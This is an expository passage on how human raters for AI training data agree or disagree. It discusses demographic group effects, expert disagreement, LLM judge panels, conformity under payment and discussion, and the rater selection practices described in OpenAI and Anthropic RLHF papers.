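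When opinions differ like this, a majority vote yields whichever view is most common in the pool. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used Cohen's κ to compare individual raters with the majority. In a collection of comments labelled for emotion, 27 of 82 raters had a κ below 0.3 with the majority on disgust. In another, labelled for positive or negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 raters fell below 0.3.

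For the sentiment data, the researchers also knew the raters' race, gender and politics. White raters had an average κ of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters 0.37, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant. This result only weakly supports Munir and colleagues' claim that majority voting is a primary site of demographic discrimination. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White rater agrees better with the majority than a randomly chosen Black rater only about 55 times in 100. The reported test also implies 2,390 observations from 1,481 raters, so it may have counted some people more than once and made the difference look more certain than it is.

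The gap between experts and crowdworkers in DICES is much larger. One trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34 per cent of conversations, and in almost all of these the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". These experts write guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy where the crowd applied its own judgement. The majority vote also exaggerates the contrast, because a conversation that 45 of 104 raters find unsafe still counts as safe.

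### Comparing agreement within and across groups

To check whether a group has a view of its own, one can compare how well its members agree with each other and with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this into a test:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha among the group's members.
2. Calculate a matching coefficient from pairs made up of one member and one outsider.
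3. Divide the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree better with each other than with outsiders.
4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each person's labels alone, and recalculate the ratio. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled data give a ratio as extreme as the real one.

The test shuffles raters between groups, keeping each rater's labels together, because labels from one person are related. Treating 350 labels from one strict rater as 350 independent pieces of evidence would make it far too easy to find group differences.

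The researchers applied the test to the 104 remaining raters in DICES and to D3, a collection of social media posts that 4,309 people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| DICES: Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| DICES: White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
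| DICES: Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| D3: Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| D3: North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| D3: China and its cultural neighbours | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

Testing many groups will produce some striking ratios by chance. In DICES, only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for this, and it is based on nine people. The evidence from D3 is stronger because its groups are much larger, and the ratios for Africa and North America survived the correction. Even so, agreement within a region was very low. North Americans agreed with each other slightly more than with everyone else, but their alpha of 0.143 is far too low to show a shared view of what is offensive.

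Which group appears to agree most also depends on the statistic. When Aroyo and colleagues compared racial groups in DICES by alpha, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. When they used the average share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters stood out for high agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". A shared tendency to choose one answer raises the average share, but alpha largely corrects for it.

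### Why groups say little about individuals

Several studies have looked for group differences in individual labels and found hardly any. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate the toxicity of comments. One version learned only from each person's earlier labels. Another also learned from everyone in the same group, defined by age, gender, education or sexual orientation. A third did the same after people had been shuffled between the groups. The three versions had F1 scores of 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men, and 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women. Using real groups instead of shuffled ones did not significantly improve the predictions for any group.

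The ecological fallacy in the title is inferring something about an individual from a group average. The experiment is limited because the models had already seen about 17 labels from each person, which may have made the person's age or gender redundant. Group membership might still help predict the labels of someone the models haven't seen before.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual raters' ratings, using five tasks, including DICES, with 2,614 raters in total. For raters the model had already seen, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. A unique ID for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The gain for familiar raters had come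 mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually. DICES has too few raters for a model to learn much about groups, but the result was the same on the sentiment task, which had 1,481.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed each rater a personal baseline and found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself in two datasets of harmful language. Earlier work on one of the datasets had found such effects, and the personal baselines may explain the difference. The method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it doesn't rule them out. Some effects appeared only for certain texts. For example, the ratings of older and younger people differed more when a comment contained more hateful words. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), the effect of gender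 disappeared after a correction for multiple tests, but attitudes such as social dominance still predicted who would label a text sexist.

Both sets of findings can be right. In the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences between raters' baselines, as did cultural zone. If a division into two equally large groups explained 5 per cent, the groups' averages would lie about 0.46 standard deviations apart. If we compared the averages of 100 people from each group, the stricter group would have the stricter average more than 99 times in 100. If we compared one person from each, the person from the stricter group would be stricter only about 63 times in 100.

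Small average differences can also be concentrated in a few items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters chosen without regard to culture would label roughly 10 per cent of items safe even though people from at least one cultural background consider them unsafe. Anyone who checks only the average difference would miss these items.

A demographic quota works best when many people rate each item, because it can then keep one group from dominating the average. With three or five raters per item, a place reserved for a young Black woman records only one woman's opinion, and another young Black woman might well disagree. A quota also does not correct for non-response, because people who sign up for a rating platform may differ from others of their own age and race. If the aim is a range of opinion, asking recruits about the beliefs that bear on the task makes more sense, though this costs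 more and people may hide unpopular views. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a broad pool and using the results to decide which characteristics matter for the rest of the work.

Another reason for quotas doesn't depend on prediction. If raters act as representatives who decide what a system may do, a group can have a claim to be included even if its members vote like everyone else.

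### Experts who disagree

Shared professional training might make agreement easier. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists each scored every reply alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

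Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on replies about attention disorders.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly the reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces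 a standard none of them holds. They also argue that longer joint training might have made the psychiatrists conform instead of judging independently.

The interviews make this believable for boundaries, but the numbers support it less than the paper suggests. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the researchers interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. But the intraclass correlation was slightly positive, so the three didn't tend to rank the replies in opposite orders. Alpha also turns negative when raters use different parts of the scale. C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the replies that A scored as a 4, but also to 92 per cent of all replies. This difference in strictness would largely have disappeared if the psychiatrists had picked the better of two replies, as raters often do for RLHF.

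Low correlations can also mean that the replies were very similar. On most scales, a psychiatrist's score was typically about half a point from the average of the three, which is fairly close on a five-point scale but too far apart to distinguish replies of similar quality. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three people can't represent psychiatry, and that nobody scored a reply twice. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

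Raters from the same field may agree on a question that divides a mixed group. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2024) had a language model insert blanks into stereotyped sentences, then asked three raters with backgrounds in academia, management and computational linguistics whether each blank was a suitable place to add context. Their Fleiss' κ was −0.08. One rater had approved 95.8 per cent of the blanks, apparently accepting any that left the sentence grammatical, while the other two also considered what the added words would mean. The researchers then had two people from human-computer interaction label a sample of the items after a similar calibration. Their Cohen's κ was 0.71.

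Govil and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new raters' shared background in computer science. That is possible, but the number of raters, the items and the statistic also changed. The change of statistic probably mattered little, since the published counts imply that the first three raters would still have scored only slightly above zero if κ had used each person's own proportions, as Cohen's does. Two people may also happen to think alike whatever their field, so one pair is too few to show that the shared background caused the improvement.

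The final dataset contains 2,291 sentences, exactly the number that at least two of the original three raters had approved. The 0.71 therefore seems to measure agreement between two people who had little say in which sentences were kept, and it is not a measure of the dataset's quality.

### Panels of LLM judges

Some developers replace human raters with a panel of LLM judges and take the majority verdict. The choice of judges raises the same problem as the choice of people. Language models train on overlapping text, and some train on each other's outputs, so they may share biases and gaps in knowledge. Suppose three judges must choose between "harmful" and "safe", and each is right 80 per cent of the time. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges that are all wrong on the same 10 per cent of items and err independently on the rest.

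| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 52% | 73% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 87% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% |

The shared blind spot makes the panel agree more often but makes its verdicts less accurate. About one unanimous verdict in seven is now wrong, so unanimity is much weaker evidence that a verdict is correct.

To find out how close real judges come to the second column, researchers need items with a dependable answer, so they can check whether the judges get the same ones wrong. The similarity between GPT-4's and Llama 3.1's labels for the Covid conversations is only a hint, because it doesn't show how many errors the models share, especially where the right answer is uncertain. The substitution test by He and colleagues doesn't show this either, since a model could blend in among human raters and still make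 the same mistakes as every other model on a panel.

A developer might try to vary a panel by telling each judge to answer as a person of a given age, race or country. In *Beyond Demographics*, such prompts had inconsistent effects on an untrained model, and training taught the model about particular raters instead of groups. That model was small and is now old, but Saakyan and colleagues found that newer models, including reasoning models, also failed to reliably reproduce the judgements of raters from different cultures. Models they trained for the purpose were more useful for finding items on which those raters disagreed.

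A project could use a model in this way to decide which items most need a broad human pool. It should also have people check a sample of the items an LLM panel agrees on unanimously, because judges with a shared blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

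## How payment, review and discussion push raters to conform

A project can recruit a varied pool, keep its dissenters, and still get artificial agreement, because raters may change their answers once they know or can guess what their colleagues say. Suppose a rater marks the advice about the landlord as safe, then switches after hearing that four colleagues marked it harmful. One of them may have told her something she didn't know, such as that a mob had attacked a landlord after a similar post. Or she may have learned nothing new but assume that four people are more likely to be right than one. Or she may still think the reply is safe and say "harmful" to avoid trouble. In each case, the project records a fifth vote for "harmful".

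Agreement becomes better evidence only when raters change their answers because they learned a new fact. To see the effect of deference, suppose that both answers are equally likely at the outset, that each rater's private judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, and that raters see earlier answers before giving their own. The first two say "harmful". Each answer multiplies the odds on "harmful" by four, bringing them to 16 to 1. A third rater who privately leans towards "safe" can only lower them to 4 to 1, so she sensibly says "harmful" too, as does everyone after her. Five such votes provide only as much evidence as the first two, so they are right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for five independent votes for "harmful". A rater who hides her view to avoid trouble also adds no evidence, and unlike the rater who defers, she doesn't believe the answer she gives.

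In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a different distinction, between informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence, where they conform to others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. Learning and deferring both count as informational. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. Asking a rater again in private may therefore reveal a view she was hiding, but it won't show whether she learned something or merely deferred.

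### Answering in front of a group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Groups of seven to nine male students called out, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 trials these students all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, while people who judge such lines alone are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

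The majority was wrong by design, so nobody could have learned anything true from it. In interviews, some subjects said they quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some went along "not to spoil your results", and some took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they did, so asking raters whether they felt pressured will probably miss much of the pressure.

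*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists retell such studies, points out that most answers were still correct. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded. Asch also found that a single opponent had little effect. The error rate was 3.6 per cent with one opponent, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, and larger majorities added little. Giving the subject one truthful ally cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. If the ally later joined the majority, errors rose to about the level seen without an ally, but they rose less if he left the room. A lone dissenter on a panel is therefore in a much weaker position than a dissenter with an ally.

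*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated Asch's conformity experiment at the University of Bern, with five confederates in each group, and analysed the answers of 202 students. When the confederates gave a wrong answer, students did too 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent of the time if they were paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The groups then answered five political questions. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of the students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions, and on two of them most students sided with the confederates whichever answer the confederates gave.

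No students answered the political questions alone, so the gap combines a push towards yes with a push towards no. Franzen and Mader also note that the students may rarely have thought about these questions, so some answers may have been non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion). Raters judging an unfamiliar kind of reply may also lack a real opinion.

Paying for correct answers doesn't reliably prevent conformity. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, money roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. In another, 391 people on Mechanical Turk answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and followed it more often when correct answers earned money. These results conflict with those of some other studies, but a plausible explanation is that payment discourages people from giving answers they know are wrong,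 while giving people who don't know the answer more reason to copy the crowd.

### Seeing other people's estimates

People also converge when nobody is watching them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money only for accuracy, so matching the others had no value in itself.

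When students saw each other's estimates, their own converged, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. These students still became more confident than students who had not seen others' estimates. The true answer's position also tended to shift from the middle of the group's range towards its edge, so the narrower range was a worse guide to the truth.

A simple identity, which Lorenz and colleagues use, explains how individuals can improve when the group doesn't:

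average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the estimates.

Each term is a squared distance. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people say 4 and 12. Their average is 8, so the group's error is 4, the spread is 16 and the average individual error is 20. They then see each other's answers and move to 7 and 9. The average is still 8 and its error still 4, but the spread has dropped to 1 and the average individual error to 5. Both people are closer to the truth, but the range between their answers no longer includes it. A project that publishes only the average has gained nothing from showing them each other's answers, even though its agreement statistic has improved.

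### Paying raters to match

Payment can also depend directly on agreement. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes a Mechanical Turk setting that compares workers' answers, and can approve work that matches the majority and reject work whose agreement score is too low. That document covers an older version of the system, but Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* still explains how to apply the policy. Workers receive payment only after approval, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. A rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, so an unpopular answer can harm a worker beyond the loss of one payment.

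Suppose a project pays a rater 10 cents if her answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's. All the raters know that about three-quarters of them think replies like the one about the landlord are safe. A rater who thinks such a reply is harmful can take her own reaction as a hint that some others feel the same, so she gives a slightly lower estimate than other raters would of the chance that her colleague will answer "safe". If her colleague answers honestly, her average earnings are as follows.

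| What the rater thinks | Chance that her colleague says "safe" | Earns by saying "safe" | Earns by saying "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is safe | 80% | 8.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
| The reply is harmful | 65% | 6.5 cents | 3.5 cents |

Both raters earn most by saying "safe". Once the dissenters realise this and switch, "harmful" earns nothing, so nobody has a reason to switch back. Agreement rises from 69 per cent to 100 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about the reply.

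Kappa would reveal raters who marked every reply "safe", but raters are more likely to guess the majority answer for each reply. They mark instructions for a bomb harmful and borderline cases safe, which can produce a high kappa even though they never report a minority view.

For some purposes, raters should predict the majority's answer. In Coyne's scheme, raters who give evidence about a community's standards should say what most people would find offensive, so it makes sense to pay them for predicting this correctly. Payment for matching can also work when the right answer is the obvious one. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, point to the practical success of the ESP Game, in which two strangers score by typing the same word for a picture. For a picture of a dog, "dog" is both correct and the best guess at what a stranger will type. But a player who recognises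 a rare breed has no reason to name it, and a project that hires specialists usually wants that kind of knowledge.

### Peer prediction and its bad equilibria

Peer prediction, which economists first proposed in 2005, adjusts the payments for matching so that raters earn most by answering honestly, without an answer key. It works because a rater's own view is evidence of what other people think. In the example, suppose a match on "harmful" pays 20 cents and a match on "safe" still pays 10. The figures in the last column double to 4 and 7 cents. A rater who thinks the reply is safe still earns most by saying so, and one who thinks it is harmful now earns 7 cents for saying so, compared with 6.5 for "safe".

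This holds only if her colleagues are honest. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can earn more by changing strategy alone, but there are others. If everyone always says "harmful", each rater earns 20 cents every time, and one who answers differently earns nothing. If everyone always says "safe", each earns 10 cents. These equilibria are called uninformative because the answers don't depend on the reply. Both pay more than honesty, which earns about 7.8 cents on average. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is an equilibrium in such schemes but usually not the best-paid one.

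In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment with nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers to see which equilibrium people choose. The workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween from one of two houses. M&M's made up 20 per cent of the sweets in one house and 70 per cent in the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received a sweet, claimed to have one kind or the other, and earned an amount that depended on everyone's claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the others' claims from earlier rounds.

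In one version, three players earned the most if they all claimed M&M's. The share of groups doing this rose from 8 per cent at the start to 46 per cent after 20 rounds. In another version, M&M's and gummy bears paid equally well, to make it harder for groups to settle on one. By the end, 36 per cent of groups had settled on gummy bears, apparently because these were slightly more common (55 per cent of sweets). At most 5 per cent of groups in either version ended with everyone telling the truth.

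Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules for groups of four. Under the first, someone could always earn more by breaking a unanimous claim. Under the second, players earned very little if they all made the same claim. Both rules largely stopped players from settling on a single answer, but no group converged on honesty. In a final version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

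The experiment made lying more attractive than it would be in most rating jobs. The instructions presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable, and the players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. Real raters have to read the reply first, and under flat pay some will click without reading. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more work. The flat-pay players also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment. Still, the groups that settled on claiming gummy bears needed only a hint about which answer was more common, and raters can get the same hint by noticing that most replies are safe.

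Later payment schemes pay raters for matching on the same item and deduct the rate at which they match on different items, much as kappa deducts chance agreement. A rater who always answers "safe" then earns nothing. But raters who all marked long replies harmful and short ones safe would still be paid, even though their answers would match for a reason unrelated to harm.

### Consensus meetings

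Many projects have raters settle their disagreements in conversation. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products, for the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. One current rater, who asked for anonymity, said that when two raters scored the same case differently, they held a consensus meeting to clarify the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

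This is one worker's testimony, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. It shows that such meetings can go wrong, but not how often. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision. In Asch's experiments a single opponent had almost no effect, but that opponent only gave an answer about the length of a line. A colleague who keeps arguing about a borderline reply could have much more influence, especially if the other rater has a deadline.

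An agreement figure calculated after raters discuss their disagreements can't show whether the better argument or the more forceful rater prevailed. Suppose two raters each judge 100 replies, are right 80 per cent of the time, and make independent errors. They agree on 68 replies, of which 64 labels are right and 4 are wrong. They discuss only the other 32, so the 4 shared errors are never examined. If the more forceful rater always wins, 80 of the final labels are correct. If argument decides instead, and the rater who is right wins three times in four, 88 are correct. The pair reaches 100 per cent agreement in both cases.

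Experiments show that discussion can reduce errors. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had about 280 students estimate quantities such as the population of London. Some then discussed each question for 90 seconds in online chat groups of eight to ten before estimating again. Their errors fell significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any. After talking, students also agreed more closely on over 80 per cent of the questions.

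This result is compatible with that of Lorenz and colleagues, although Gürçay and colleagues present it as an answer to them. The lower errors were those of individual students, which can fall when people merely move towards the middle of their group. In the model that Gürçay and colleagues propose, a second estimate is a mixture of the student's first estimate and the group's median, with more weight on the first estimate if the student was confident. The students exchanged reasons, so some probably learned something, but deference could also have lowered the errors.

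A dominant speaker seems to help or hurt a group's accuracy depending on the initial estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few initial estimates were far too high, since these distort a plain average, and to hurt when the estimates were more evenly spread. The analysis covers only numerical questions with a right answer. Raters who use a five-point scale or choose between "harmful" and "safe" cannot give such extreme answers, so a dominant rater probably helps less.

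### Adjudication after independent labelling

A project can avoid most of this ambiguity by measuring agreement before anyone discusses or overrules a label. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) did this for a test of whether language models can find passages in news articles that exploit readers' mental shortcuts, such as an appeal to authority in place of evidence. Two trained raters independently labelled 50 articles for nine such triggers. Their average κ was 0.53 on whether an article contained a trigger, and their F1 score was 0.50 on which words carried it. A third person, the paper's first author, reviewed the labels and settled the final set only after agreement had been measured.

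Fettach and De Bie publish both figures for each trigger and treat the raters' agreement as the practical ceiling for the models. The best model scored 0.22 at finding the triggers, which looks less bad compared with the human raters' 0.50 than it would compared with a supposedly perfect answer key.

The separate figures also show some of the adjudicator's influence. One rater found appeals to popularity in three articles and the other in four, and they gave the same answer on 45 of the 50. They must therefore have marked six articles between them, but the final set has seven, so at least one was marked by neither rater. For negative language, one rater marked 24 articles and the other 11, and the final set has 23, close to the higher count. This is acceptable if the final labels are meant to apply the researchers' own definitions, but anyone who uses them should know that they partly reflect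 one person's judgement.

Earlier influences also affect agreement measured before adjudication. During two trial rounds, Fettach and De Bie had removed several kinds of trigger that the raters couldn't reliably tell apart. That is a sensible way to build a usable test, but the κ of 0.53 describes only the triggers that remained.

### Delphi panels

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer proposed in 1963, is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. As Gürçay and colleagues describe it, panellists first answer independently. A moderator then circulates the answers and reasons anonymously, panellists revise their answers, and the process repeats until they reach consensus. Deutsch and Gerard expected normative influence to weaken when people believe nobody can identify their answers, so anonymity should make it easier to keep dissenting. Gürçay and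 colleagues cite a 1999 review in which Delphi panels were usually more accurate than both independent individuals and ordinary discussion groups.

Anonymity doesn't prevent deference, however. The students in Zurich saw only anonymous numbers and still converged. Giving reasons along with the numbers lets panellists learn from each other, and Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which a panel that received both was more accurate than one that received only statistics. If a moderator keeps going until the panel agrees, the agreement also partly reflects the moderator's persistence.

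Consensus can also rise because dissenters leave. Suppose a panel defines consensus as 75 per cent agreement, and 14 of its 20 experts, or 70 per cent, say a reply is harmful. If two dissenters change their minds after the feedback, 16 of 20 agree, or 80 per cent. If nobody changes their mind but three of the six dissenters skip the second round, 14 of 17 agree, or 82 per cent. In either case, the panel can report that consensus emerged in round two.

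The moderator can tell these cases apart by recalculating first-round agreement using only the experts who stayed. If two experts changed their minds, agreement still rises from 70 to 80 per cent. If three left, agreement among the rest was already 82 per cent in the first round and doesn't change. A short written reason from each expert who changed their answer can help show whether they had learned a new fact or had only seen that they were outnumbered.

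## How AI developers and their vendors select, instruct and check raters

Companies that train chatbots often screen raters, instruct them and correct their labels in the same project, so several causes of agreement affect the same data. The fullest public accounts of this work are in papers that developers published between 2019 and 2023.

### OpenAI's summaries

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers hired raters through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They gave the raters written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Many pairs of outputs were so similar that neither was clearly better, so agreement was low, which made it harder for Scale to check its workers. The researchers also warned against using the same raters to train and evaluate a model, because a high score would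 then show only that the model had learned what those raters reward, including their quirks.

The raters turned out to like summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In this follow-up project, OpenAI's researchers therefore trained raters to judge as they did. They wanted summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. They worked as follows:

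1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, had a few raters do the same, discussed the disagreements and wrote instructions.
2. New raters went through paid training. On some comparisons, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Raters then compared summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Most comparisons went to one rater, but 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.
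4. The researchers used the shared pool to estimate each rater's quality, and showed raters where they had disagreed. Raters could discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers about disagreements.
5. The researchers fired the raters who performed worst.

Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another: 77 and 73 per cent of the time on one set of summaries, with overlapping margins of error. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to 80 per cent on the easiest, but reached about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. The discussed comparisons may have been different ones, so the figures don't isolate the effect of discussion. The raters also had a place to discuss hard cases, which may explain some of their agreement.

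Leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, and leaving out less confident labels made it less accurate. The researchers had already turned away people who failed the rater training, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of excluding those people.

A single rater matched the researchers on 72 per cent of comparisons, and the majority of three raters matched them on 77 per cent. If each rater had a 72 per cent chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, independently of the other raters, the majority would have matched them on 81 per cent. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, either because these were hard or because the raters shared a view that the researchers did not. The project still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

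### InstructGPT

OpenAI used similar methods for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers chose about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork. They considered:

- how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political;
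- how often candidates ranked replies as they did;
- how well candidates answered sensitive requests, in the researchers' opinion;
- which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech about.

The 75 per cent cutoff applied to raters' agreement with the researchers, not with one another, on flagging sensitive text and comparing replies. The cutoff was soft, because the researchers made the final choice subjectively. They also asked candidates about cultural groups, because they wanted a team that could recognise many kinds of sensitive speech but could not legally hire by demographic group. The selection process therefore sought varied knowledge while rewarding agreement with the researchers. Someone who knew a community well could still lose marks for disagreeing with them about what its members find offensive.

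The raters who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. These figures give no evidence that screening raised agreement, but they don't show that it lowered agreement either, because the two groups may have rated different replies. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by a wide margin.

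In another test, the researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of choices by raters in the group left out. They therefore predicted new raters' choices almost as well, at least when those raters had passed the same screening.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their own preferences shaped the ratings, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room: "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They add that the raters' choices also depended on being paid and on who gave the instructions, and they don't claim that their raters are the right source of preferences. Coyne therefore treats these raters as extending the designers' judgement.

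The researchers changed the instructions during the project. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who thought the advice about the landlord was useful but harmful could have ranked it above a cautious reply in the training data and below it in the final evaluations, without changing their opinion.

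The researchers also asked raters at first whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

A preference written into the instructions can also show up in the finished model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspect this was partly because the instructions told raters to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. Raters who agreed that such replies were better may have been following the instructions rather than their own judgment.

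### Anthropic's choice not to filter on agreement

Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In conversations about helpfulness, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

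Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering workers by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to assess. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They banned a few workers for very poor work and told everyone that "lying isn't helpful".

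Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers call poor. The three projects published the following figures.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
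| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so Anthropic's 63 per cent is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and OpenAI's 77 per cent is just over half. The difference may reflect the tasks as well as OpenAI's training and screening. OpenAI's raters compared short summaries of a single post, while Anthropic's compared replies in open-ended conversations, where there is more to disagree about. No project ran both policies on the same replies.

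The data was useful despite the low agreement. Reward models trained on it did much better than plain language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Crowdworkers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time. The comparison with writers is weaker evidence, because crowdworkers had also supplied the training data, and OpenAI's researchers had warned in 2019 against having the same group supply the training data and judge the results.

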